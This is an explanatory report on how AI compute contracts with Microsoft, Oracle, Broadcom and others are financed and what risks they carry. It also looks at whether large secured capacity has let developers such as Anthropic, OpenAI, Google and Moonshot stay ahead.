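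The two totals are similar in size but contain different things. Microsoft's includes subscriptions to its office software and part of LinkedIn's business, spread over many customers. Oracle's includes AI contracts for which the customer supplies the chips or pays for them in advance, so Oracle has to invest much less per dollar of that backlog than per dollar of the OpenAI contract. CoreWeave's "revenue backlog" includes more than RPO. Adding the suppliers' figures together would also count some capacity twice, because Microsoft rents it from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers.

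Amy Hood told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog the previous month, or $281 billion. Her July figures imply a lower share. Excluding OpenAI, the backlog had grown 25% in a year. If none of the $368 billion backlog in June 2025 had come from OpenAI, other customers' backlog would have grown to $460 billion, leaving $218 billion, or 32% of the total, for OpenAI.

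But OpenAI did owe something in June 2025. Hood's January figures imply that it owed about $29 billion at the end of 2024. If it owed the same amount in June 2025, its share a year later was about 37%. That share has probably fallen a little since, because OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026).

Oracle depends on OpenAI at least as much. If Oracle's backlog includes the whole $300 billion contract, OpenAI accounts for 45% of the August total. Anthropic has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, about 7% of Microsoft's September backlog. It matters more to Amazon and Google, to which it has committed at least $110.0 billion and $121.3 billion. OpenAI has also committed at least $138 billion to Amazon, which brings the two developers' commitments to Amazon to about $248 billion.

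When an analyst asked in January about OpenAI's 45% share of Microsoft's backlog, Hood talked mainly about the other 55%, roughly $350 billion, which she called larger and more diversified than most competitors' backlogs (Microsoft). That is a good reason to think Microsoft would survive losing OpenAI, but it is little help in estimating how much of OpenAI's $281 billion commitment Microsoft will collect.

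### Contracts, chips and buildings last for different lengths of time

A supplier recovers its costs over several years, and its customer's contract may end first. These are some of the periods involved.

| Item | Length |
|---|---|
| Average duration of Microsoft's backlog, June 2026 | 2.3 years |
| Oracle's contract with OpenAI | 5 years |
| Anthropic's chip leases | 5 years |
| Period over which Microsoft spreads the cost of servers | 6 years |
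| Some of Anthropic's power contracts | 20 years |
| Period over which Microsoft spreads the cost of data center buildings | 25 years, raised from 15 in July 2026 |

On the January call, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked Hood how investors could be comfortable that Microsoft would earn enough from AI servers over all six years, when the backlog's average duration was only two and a half.

Hood replied that the average combines short contracts for office software with longer ones for Azure. She said most of the AI chips Microsoft was buying were "already contracted for most of their useful life", and some of its largest customers had signed for the chips' entire life. She added that margins on such contracts improve over time because Microsoft gets more efficient at running the equipment.

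Microsoft's own figures support her more than Moerdler implied. If the contracts had an average of 2.5 years left and customers paid evenly, at least 40% of the backlog would become revenue within a year. Microsoft expected only about 25%. The 2.5-year average therefore seems to measure how long Microsoft waits for a typical dollar of revenue. A customer that pays evenly over five years would produce that average. Payments that grow over time could also explain part of the gap between 40% and 25%. Either way, the 2.5-year figure is not directly comparable with six years of depreciation.

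The weakness in Hood's reply is that a six-year contract protects Microsoft only if the customer lasts six years. Microsoft has exchanged the risk that its chips become obsolete for the risk that OpenAI can't pay. The two risks are closely related, because OpenAI is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, which is also when old chips would be hardest to rent to anyone else.

So far old chips have held their value well. Oracle's customers used 97.9% of its AI chips in the quarter to August 2026, and Oracle renewed or resold capacity at prices 20% higher, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. Satya Nadella made a similar point about Microsoft's older equipment, which can run the latest models with software updates. But these results come from a period of shortage. A chip in high demand in 2026 may not earn enough to cover its electricity in a glut, when newer chips that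 do the same work for much less money are idle.

The mismatch between contract length and asset life is longer for buildings than for hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $44 billion, of which about $14 billion is for the site rather than the hardware. A supplier that spreads the site cost over 15 years still has $9.3 billion to recover when a five-year contract ends. If it spreads the cost over 25 years, it has $11.2 billion left. The longer period is reasonable if the building stays useful, and Microsoft cites its operating history for the change. But it leaves more of the cost to be recovered from customers who have not yet signed contracts.

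The change also affects how much Microsoft appears to spend. Accountants generally treat a lease that covers most of a building's life as if the tenant had bought the building, and Microsoft counts these finance leases as capital spending. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. Hood said that more of Microsoft's leases would now fall outside capital spending, but that its investment plans for 2026 were otherwise unchanged. Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast to about $175 billion (Microsoft), although it will owe the same rent.

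### Microsoft has more room for error than Oracle

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for buildings and equipment. Microsoft still has plenty, while Oracle spends more than it takes in.

| | Microsoft, quarter to June 2026 | Oracle, quarter to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Cash from operations | $55.4 billion | $23 billion |
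| Capital spending | $41 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | $19.6 billion | −$5 billion |
| Backlog compared with a year's revenue | 2.0 times | 7.4 times |

The last row uses Microsoft's revenue for the year to June 2026 and Oracle's forecast of at least $90 billion for the year to May 2027. Once OpenAI's payments to Oracle reached their average of $60 billion a year, they would equal two-thirds of that $90 billion. Microsoft's receipts from OpenAI, even at $10 billion a quarter, are about 11% of its revenue.

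Oracle spent $17.97 billion on capital expenditures that quarter, net of customer prepayments, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Customers therefore covered about $10.5 billion. If Oracle had paid that share itself, its free cash flow would have been closer to −$16 billion. Free cash flow for the full year to May 2026 was −$23.7 billion (Oracle).

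Oracle has had to raise the difference. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity (Oracle), and in the quarter to August it sold $20 billion of new shares. New shares dilute existing shareholders but never have to be repaid, so they are safer than debt for funding a contract that depends on one customer.

Oracle has also changed its terms for new business. Most of the growth in its backlog from December 2025 to May 2026 came from contracts under which customers prepaid for the chips or supplied them. Such hardware totaled $75 billion by May. Over the summer, Oracle signed more than $30 billion of further AI contracts and said these contracts would not increase the amount it had to raise.

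These terms greatly reduce Oracle's risk. If a customer prepaid $10 billion for chips and then left, Oracle would have an empty data hall but no debt for the hardware. However, only a developer with a lot of cash can sign such a contract, and the terms don't reduce the risk in contracts Oracle signed earlier without them.

Microsoft has begun to borrow as well. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September and expected to spend over $50 billion in the next, according to 东方财富网's *微软财报会实录* (2026). Scott (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to sell $25 billion of notes, mostly to pay for data centers, and that its free cash flow fell about 23% from a year earlier. The 12% fall in new bookings, which Scott sees as a warning, probably means little because the comparison is with the same quarter of 2025, when bookings more than doubled.

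Microsoft's larger obligation is about $365 billion of data center leases that, according to Scott, had not yet started in September. That is more than half the size of its backlog. Microsoft has therefore promised its landlords years of payments for capacity that does not exist yet, much as OpenAI has done with Microsoft.

In July, Moerdler asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry built too much. She answered that chips are most of the cost and Microsoft orders them late, so it could slow its purchases. Land and buildings cost less, and it could delay construction or fill buildings more gradually. Microsoft could also use spare capacity to run its own software. Her answer is strong for buildings that Microsoft has not started but weaker for $365 billion of leases, because a landlord that has finished a building will want rent on the agreed date.

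Microsoft can also shift risk to smaller suppliers. Bloomberg reported in November that Microsoft was withdrawing from neocloud projects it considered risky, and the Financial Times reported that Microsoft would not use an option to more than double its deal with Nscale in Texas. Microsoft has not confirmed either report. Microsoft loses little by abandoning such an option, but a neocloud that had planned for the larger project would have to find another customer. Nscale has also promised Anthropic that it will use its best efforts to find financing, which will be harder if lenders see Microsoft pulling back.

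### If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle

A rough calculation shows where the money would run out. Suppose Oracle has finished all 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI, at Epoch AI's figures of $30 billion a gigawatt for hardware and $14 billion for the site. Suppose also that Oracle borrowed the full $135 billion for hardware at 6% interest, to be repaid in equal parts over five years, and that landlords paid the $63 billion for the sites and charge Oracle 10% of that a year in rent. The interest rate and rent are invented. The table shows the first year, before power and staff costs.

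| | OpenAI pays in full | New tenants pay half as much | No tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $60.0 billion | $30.0 billion | $0 |
| Rent to landlords | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Interest | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Debt repayment | $27.0 billion | $27.0 billion | $27.0 billion |
| Left for Oracle | $18.6 billion | −$11.4 billion | −$41.4 billion |

Oracle's operations brought in $32.0 billion in the year to May 2026, so it could cover the shortfall in the middle case if it stopped building elsewhere. In the last case, with no tenant, it could still pay the $14.4 billion of rent and interest, but it would have to persuade its lenders to postpone most of the repayments. The example overstates Oracle's debt, because the company has paid for some of its expansion with new shares, customer prepayments and credit from suppliers.

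The middle case is the more likely one if only OpenAI is in trouble. Microsoft took the space at Abilene within weeks of OpenAI turning it down, and OpenAI's customers would still need computing from whichever developer they moved to. The last case requires an industry-wide slump.

Landlords would lose nothing as long as Oracle paid the rent, even if the buildings stood empty. This is why a company like Crusoe can build for a customer as young as OpenAI when Oracle signs the lease. If Oracle also stopped paying, the loss would depend on how much the landlord had borrowed. Suppose a landlord borrowed 80% of the $14 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site, and the next tenant pays 40% less rent. If the site's value also falls 40%, to $8.4 billion, the landlord loses the $2.8 billion it invested and its lenders lose another $2.8 billion.

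Microsoft could handle a default by OpenAI more easily. It would lose roughly $10 billion of income a quarter, but its operations generated $55.4 billion of cash in the quarter to June, and it could move the chips to Copilot or to Azure customers who are waiting for capacity. It would also lose much of the value of its 27% stake in OpenAI.

### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Suppliers can keep a developer buying by giving it money or lending it their credit. The simplest way is to buy equity, as Microsoft did in its original investment in OpenAI. By 2026 the amounts were much larger. Amazon reportedly invested $50 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies was conditional on its listing and other terms.

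Such conditions protect the supplier, which keeps its money if the developer runs into trouble early, but they also make the developer's funding less reliable. A compute commitment usually has no matching condition, so a developer could lose the investment and still owe the minimum payments.

Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI is less certain than any of these because it was part of the 2025 letter of intent. But a chip company has a stronger incentive to invest in a customer than a cloud company does. In the earlier example of circular spending, a cloud company recovered $1 billion by providing computing that cost it $700 million. A chip company that could make $1 billion of chips for $300 million would risk much less of its own money, provided nobody else wanted those chips.

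Broadcom has chosen loans and guarantees instead. Its $42 billion credit line could cover a third of the rent that Anthropic owes on leased equipment over five years. At 9% interest, borrowing the full amount would cost Anthropic about $3.8 billion a year. The credit line makes a missed payment less likely in a bad year, but other lenders could also take longer to learn that Anthropic can't pay the rent from its revenue.

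### The companies that buy Anthropic's chips

Most of Broadcom's risk comes from special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that borrow money, buy chips and lease them to a developer. Anthropic gets the chips without borrowing the purchase price, and its rent repays the lenders.

The first large chip financing reportedly closed in June 2026. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed a $35 billion debt financing, split into three layers, to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

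- Banks bought $6 billion of the safest notes, at an interest rate one percentage point above that of US government debt.
- Investors including Apollo's insurance company, Athene, bought $24 billion of notes at 5.75%.
- Others bought $4.5 billion at 8.5%, without Broadcom's backing.

An Apollo unit provided another $800 million as equity and became the vehicle's owner. Broadcom backed the first two layers with residual value support. If Anthropic fails to pay rent for a certain time, the vehicle sells the chips, and Broadcom pays the holders of the backed notes whatever the sale doesn't cover. Morgan Stanley had arranged similar protection for the debt behind Meta's Hyperion data center, and those bonds traded much like Meta's own.

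To see how the layers share a loss, suppose Anthropic stops paying two years into a five-year lease, when the vehicle has repaid 40% of each debt layer. The vehicle still owes $18.0 billion on the backed notes and $2.7 billion on the others. The chips cost $35.3 billion, the sum of the original debt and the equity.

| Price the chips fetch | Sale proceeds | Broadcom pays | Holders of unbacked notes receive | Owner receives |
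|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of cost | $24.7 billion | Nothing | $2.7 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 50% of cost | $17.7 billion | $0.3 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30% of cost | $10.6 billion | $7.4 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

In a healthy market, chips might resell for half their original price after two years. But TPUs have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's chips because they need their own software. The most obvious buyers are Google and developers that already use TPUs, and Anthropic would just have left that group.

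A second vehicle took longer to arrange. In August, Blackstone was in early talks with investors about a financing of at least $36 billion for Anthropic's TPUs, according to 鲍, in *黑石拟牵头360亿美元融资，Anthropic与谷歌的资金闭环再扩一环*. There is no sign that a deal of that size closed. By October, the plan under discussion, code-named Project North Star, was for $60 billion and would pay for about 1.5 gigawatts (Chang (2026), in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*). It may well be a larger version of the August plan, since the lender, borrower and kind of chip are the same, but no company has confirmed the connection.

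On 26 October the companies announced a $63 billion transaction in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). A new vehicle will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. It will receive its first deliveries in 2027. The lenders have now committed the money, whereas in August the talks were at an early stage. But the companies wrote only that the transaction "will be executed" and gave no closing date.

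Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging about $43.5 billion of first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the vehicle's assets, according to 金融界's *博通与美银黑石等达成630亿美元交易，为Anthropic采购芯片提供融资* (2026). Broadcom again backs this part, which makes up 69% of the total, whereas it backed about 87% of the debt in June. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, which is repaid only after the first-lien debt.

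Investors are therefore taking up to $19.5 billion of risk without Broadcom's backing, more than four times as much as in June. They are still willing to finance Anthropic, but they want a higher return. Chang reports that Anthropic offered Blackstone a total return of more than 10%, compared with 8.5% interest on June's unbacked notes.

Google has also found an investor to buy its chips for other uses. Campbell reports in *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* that in May, Blackstone announced a joint venture with Google and promised $5 billion to buy 500 megawatts of TPUs for a new computing company. At Project North Star's price of about $40 billion a gigawatt, 500 megawatts would cost about $20 billion, so presumably the $5 billion is equity and the venture will have to borrow the rest.

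### Does supplier financing inflate demand?

Ed Elson, a podcast host and analyst whom 鲍 quotes, describes the arrangement as a loop. Google invests billions in Anthropic, which uses the money to rent Google's chips and, when that isn't enough, borrows billions more from Blackstone. The danger is that a supplier builds more in response to demand it created itself.

The criticism fits the equity investments better than the vehicles, because Blackstone's money comes from outside the loop and Blackstone expects it back with interest. But the lenders behind the backed notes mostly had to assess Broadcom's credit rather than Anthropic's, and Broadcom's good credit rating made the chips cheaper for Anthropic.

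How much Broadcom's backing lowered the cost of the chips depends on what lenders would have charged without it. Repaying $100 over five years costs $23.58 a year at 5.75%, the rate on most of the backed notes, and $25.38 at 8.5%, the rate on the unbacked ones. At the unbacked rate, the chips would have cost about 8% more a year. The buyer's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so it would probably not have bought far fewer chips for that reason.

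The stronger version of the objection is that lenders might have refused to provide $30 billion on Anthropic's credit at any price. In June, investors took only $4.5 billion without backing, which fits that view. But in October, Blackstone was willing to lead a much larger unbacked layer, which is evidence against it. Together, the deals suggest that supplier backing made Anthropic's purchases faster and somewhat larger but did not create the demand for them.

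It is also reasonable for suppliers to share this risk. Broadcom knows better than a bank what its chips will be worth in three years, and it can influence that value through its software and support. Its profit on the sale also compensates it for the guarantee. Someone has to bear the risk of building years ahead of demand, and a large chip company can bear it better than a young developer that would go bankrupt after one bad forecast.

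The June interest rates roughly indicate how large investors thought the risk was. If holders of the unbacked notes expected to lose everything in a default and wanted no extra reward for taking the risk, the difference between 8.5% and 5.75% would compensate them for a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. Investors normally do want a reward, so their actual estimate was probably lower. A diversified fund could tolerate even a 12% chance of default, but the risk is more serious for Broadcom because the amounts are so large.

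Broadcom would initially back $73.5 billion of debt across the two vehicles, although its exposure should shrink as Anthropic pays rent. The credit line could add as much as $42 billion, but adding the two figures would overstate Broadcom's risk. If Anthropic borrows from the credit line to pay rent, and the vehicle uses that rent to repay debt Broadcom backs, Broadcom's exposure to the credit line replaces its exposure to that debt.

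Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that the platform behind the June deal would deploy more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At Project North Star's price, that would cost about $800 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share as in October, it would have to guarantee roughly $550 billion.

Guarantees of this kind are most likely to cost Broadcom money when it can least afford it. Broadcom pays only if a developer defaults and the used chips sell for very little, which would probably happen during a slump in AI. Its sales of new chips would also fall then, partly because buyers could get used ones cheaply. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. A guarantee from a company outside the AI industry would be worth more to lenders, but such a company would have less reason to offer one.

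### Who ends up holding the debt

The banks plan to sell about half of October's first-lien debt to buyers of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, 金融界 reports. When Bloomberg reported the June deal, the arrangers had already passed about half of that debt to other institutions. Insurers like such notes because a steady income over a known period helps them match the payments they owe to policyholders.

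Spreading the debt limits how much any one lender can lose if both Anthropic and Broadcom fail. But an investor can still take on the same risk several times. A pension fund might own Broadcom's shares, notes that Broadcom guarantees, Oracle's bonds and a share of a data center, all of which would lose value if OpenAI and Anthropic needed much less computing.

Shareholders of the developers and suppliers would lose first, but a fall in share prices alone rarely forces anyone into default. Debt is more dangerous to the wider financial system because borrowers must pay on fixed dates. A landlord that misses a payment may have to sell its building when others are selling theirs, which lowers prices and weakens the collateral behind other lenders' loans. The shift from funding data centers with profits to funding them with debt therefore adds more risk than the amount of spending alone would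 suggest.

Nadella told investors in July that "all of us" were reading a book about 1873, when a bank that had financed American railroads failed and set off a financial panic. He drew the lesson that Microsoft needs a wide mix of customers and must "run an efficient railroad".

The comparison is less comforting for lenders. A bankrupt railroad's track could carry trains for a new owner for decades, so it kept its value for a creditor who waited. A data center's building and grid connection also last for many years, but its chips, which make up about two-thirds of the cost, lose most of their value within the six-year useful life that Microsoft assumes. A lender that waits out a long slump may therefore have little left to sell.

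## What secured capacity has bought, on the evidence to December 2026

Developers sign these contracts partly to get ahead of competitors that have less computing capacity. So far, the extra capacity has helped them serve more customers and do more research, but it has not kept the best openly available models more than several months behind.

### What happened when developers ran short

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, only subscribers to its $200-a-month plan could use it at first. Sam Altman wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs" and would add tens of thousands the next week. Subscribers to the $20 plan began getting access about a week later. In March a popular new image generator overloaded OpenAI's GPUs, so the company limited how many images people could make. Altman then warned customers to expect delays to new releases.

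In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions and said they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. This is weaker evidence of a shortage. Anthropic said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and a company with plenty of chips would also want to stop that.

The 2026 shortage is more informative because it shows what happened when capacity arrived. Anthropic began renting computing capacity from SpaceX in May, and its revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters, despite price cuts. It could not have served that much demand without more capacity. But it also released better models in those months, so the added capacity doesn't explain the whole increase.

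Usage limits probably understate the effect of a chip shortage. A developer can take chips from its researchers and use them to serve customers, who then notice nothing, but its next model may arrive later. Microsoft does the reverse when it gives its own teams chips that Azure could have sold.

### Most of the computing goes to research

AI companies use much of their computing capacity for research and could move some of it to serving customers. Anthropic spent only about 27% of its computing bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had a similar split in 2024, with about $5 billion spent on research computing and $2 billion on inference. Most of the research money went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

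In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI says training and inference receive comparable amounts of computing and expects them to grow together, because better models can do more work that customers will pay for. Outsiders have had little data to test this with. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing how it allocates computing and how much of its research is done by AI.

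A single training run now accounts for a small part of a frontier lab's computing. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours, or about a month on 100,000 chips. The run would cost about $163 million at the spring 2026 rent of $2.35 per chip-hour. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter was about 60 times that amount.

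### Algorithms have mattered more than the size of the training run

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes from the company's record that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. But he calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

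Some of the best evidence concerns OpenAI's models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's article. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. The last column is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
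| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3, which had gone through much more reinforcement learning. A larger first stage of training was therefore not enough to produce the strongest model. Reinforcement learning at o3's scale also uses a lot of computing.

Kaplan's disclosure also affects earlier estimates of how much computing contributes to model capability. Epoch AI compares frontier models' capability scores with the computing used to train them, and attributes the rest of the improvement to better software. If outsiders overestimated how much computing went into Claude, as Anthropic says they typically did, they may have attributed too much of the improvement to computing.

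But better algorithms and more computing are hard to separate, because some techniques help little in a small training run and a lot in a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer with small runs would gain only 10% from it, and might test it and reject it. Davidson thinks this effect is small over the few months between a company's measurements, but it matters more when comparing a rich developer with a poor one.

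### How much research capacity speeds up progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers another test of what research computing is worth. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

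Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which progress depends on both:

*Progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45*

If AI doubles research labour and computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If computing doubles too, the factor is 2. With four times the labour, the factor is 2.1 without extra computing and 4 if computing also quadruples. A developer with plenty of AI research labour but too few chips would therefore lose much of the benefit.

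METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli divides that 80% according to the exponents, giving AI 44 percentage points and the extra computing 36. The division assumes that each additional unit of computing costs the same. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have bought less, and AI's share would be higher. Tadepalli calculates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of computing for AI's share to return to the full 80%.

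Anthropic's costs probably did not rise that fast. Its computing spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. If none of that growth came from rising prices, the amount of computing Anthropic bought would be doubling twice a year, and Tadepalli's condition would mean a sixfold rise in the cost of an additional unit. H100 rents rose only 38% between October 2025 and the following spring. Anthropic paid more than that for short-term capacity, but nothing suggests a sixfold increase. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, so the 36 points are a rough estimate of computing's contribution.

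### Google caught up after falling behind with plenty of chips

Google expected to spend about $200 billion on AI data centers and equipment in 2026, according to 鲍 in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注，核心押注"递归自我改进"*. Owning capacity was not enough for Google to lead all year. In August, SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, was "no longer a frontier lab", and blamed departures from the reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of computing. According to the blog post *And Then There Were Two*, more than 20% of the TPUs made through the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, whose models were better than Google's.

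Google recovered quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's last model of that class. Argon's general release came on 13 October, five months before the early end of the wide range forecast by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had judged Google to be far behind.

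*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google credited Argon's unusually high score to more compute and to organizational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of its research from AI, which makes compute a more likely explanation. But Google did not say how much each cause contributed, and it sells compute, so it benefits when people believe that compute produces better models.

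Part of Argon's score came from using more computation on each answer. It generated an average of 62,000 tokens, or pieces of words, for each task in the index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. At Google's standard prices, Argon would cost about 20% more per task than GPT-6 Astra. Google's capacity let it catch up this way, but by mid-November newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI led Epoch AI's index.

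### Moonshot has far less and is three months behind

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has far less computing capacity than Amazon but a stronger open model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind.

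Other estimates of the gap differ. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the gap at 3.4 months in June, but it used the same scores as Raschka, so the two estimates aren't independent. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't easily tune a model for questions they have never seen, so the private results are probably closer to the difference customers would notice on new work.

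Comparing released models also leaves out the leading developers' unreleased models. By September Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its capability index, while Fable 5.2, its strongest public model in December, scored 179.4. Anthropic's internal models were therefore at least two months ahead of its public ones. Moonshot may also have unreleased models, but if it doesn't, it was actually at least five months behind the frontier.

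Moonshot's access to computing may now get worse. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

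Suppose Moonshot now releases a model every six months, each three months behind the frontier at release. Each model is nine months behind by the time the next one arrives, so the average lag is six months. With one release a year, the lag would grow from three months to 15 and average nine. The average would probably be even longer, because each model would also be developed with less compute.

The doubling is Moonshot's forecast, and the company would have reason to exaggerate it if it wanted to keep its access. It is still plausible because chips made in China can replace only part of the loss. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Moonshot's record suggests that a developer can follow the leaders closely with much less computing capacity, but its forecast suggests that it needs some minimum amount.

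### Falling costs can make a contract better or worse

Followers also benefit from how quickly AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI (September 2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tests. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, which is more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study that found costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

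When better software lowers costs, a developer with a fixed contract can do more work on the chips it already rents. But if costs fall because of better chips, competitors that have not yet signed contracts benefit, and the developer has to match their prices.

Suppose a developer must pay $50 million a year for computing. In the first year, its chips can run 100 million tasks, which it sells for $1 each. Each year after that, the market price per task falls 13-fold, while software improvements let the same chips run five times as many tasks as the year before.

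| Year | Price per task | Tasks needed to cover the $50 million | Tasks the chips can run | Revenue at full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.00 | 50 million | 100 million | $100 million |
| Second | 7.7 cents | 650 million | 500 million | $38 million |
| Third | 0.59 cents | 8.45 billion | 2.5 billion | $15 million |

Usage has to grow 6.5-fold in the second year to cover the bill, but the chips can't handle that much. The developer loses $12 million even if the chips are never idle. It would still lose money if the contract price fell 20% a year, because the second year's bill would be $40 million. If software improved 13-fold instead, the chips could run 1.3 billion tasks and revenue would stay at $100 million, provided customers wanted that many.

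Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated from marketplace and Azure data that a 1% fall in price raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If that held for a 13-fold fall, which is a big assumption, customers would buy at least 13 times as much. The developer would then have enough customers, and its problem would be old chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing grew 2.6-fold, so an average unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Some of that gain comes from newer chips, so a developer with a long contract for older ones would miss that part.

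The example leaves out the main way developers avoid this problem, which is to sell work that earlier models could not do. Anthropic cut prices in 2026, but its customers were paying for this kind of work, and by the third quarter each dollar it spent on computing brought in more than twice as much revenue as at the end of 2025. A developer in that position can afford a fixed contract only while it keeps releasing models that are better than the cheap ones.

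### Capacity is harder to copy than a model

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) finds strong economies of scale in developing large models, because a developer pays for research and training once and can spread that cost over all its customers. It describes competition among the leading developers as fierce but sees a risk that a few companies will come to dominate. The paper analyses the economics of these costs and does not measure how many companies the need for computing has kept out of the market.

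Customer data suggests that dominance would be hard to keep. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can buy many developers' models. New models won users quickly, and their use levelled off within weeks. Many applications used several models at once. OpenRouter's customers chose a service designed for switching, so they are probably less loyal than a large company that has built Claude or ChatGPT into its work.

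Capability alone offers little protection from competitors. Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier's performance within about a year, and concluded that an advantage based on a fixed level of capability would be hard to keep. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues that the best closed models nevertheless stay ahead commercially because they keep making more valuable tasks possible. He counts only four substantive companies selling closed models through an API, while many more release open ones. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he adds that closed developers could improve their models directly from users' feedback, which would give a company with the capacity to serve more people an advantage in training too.

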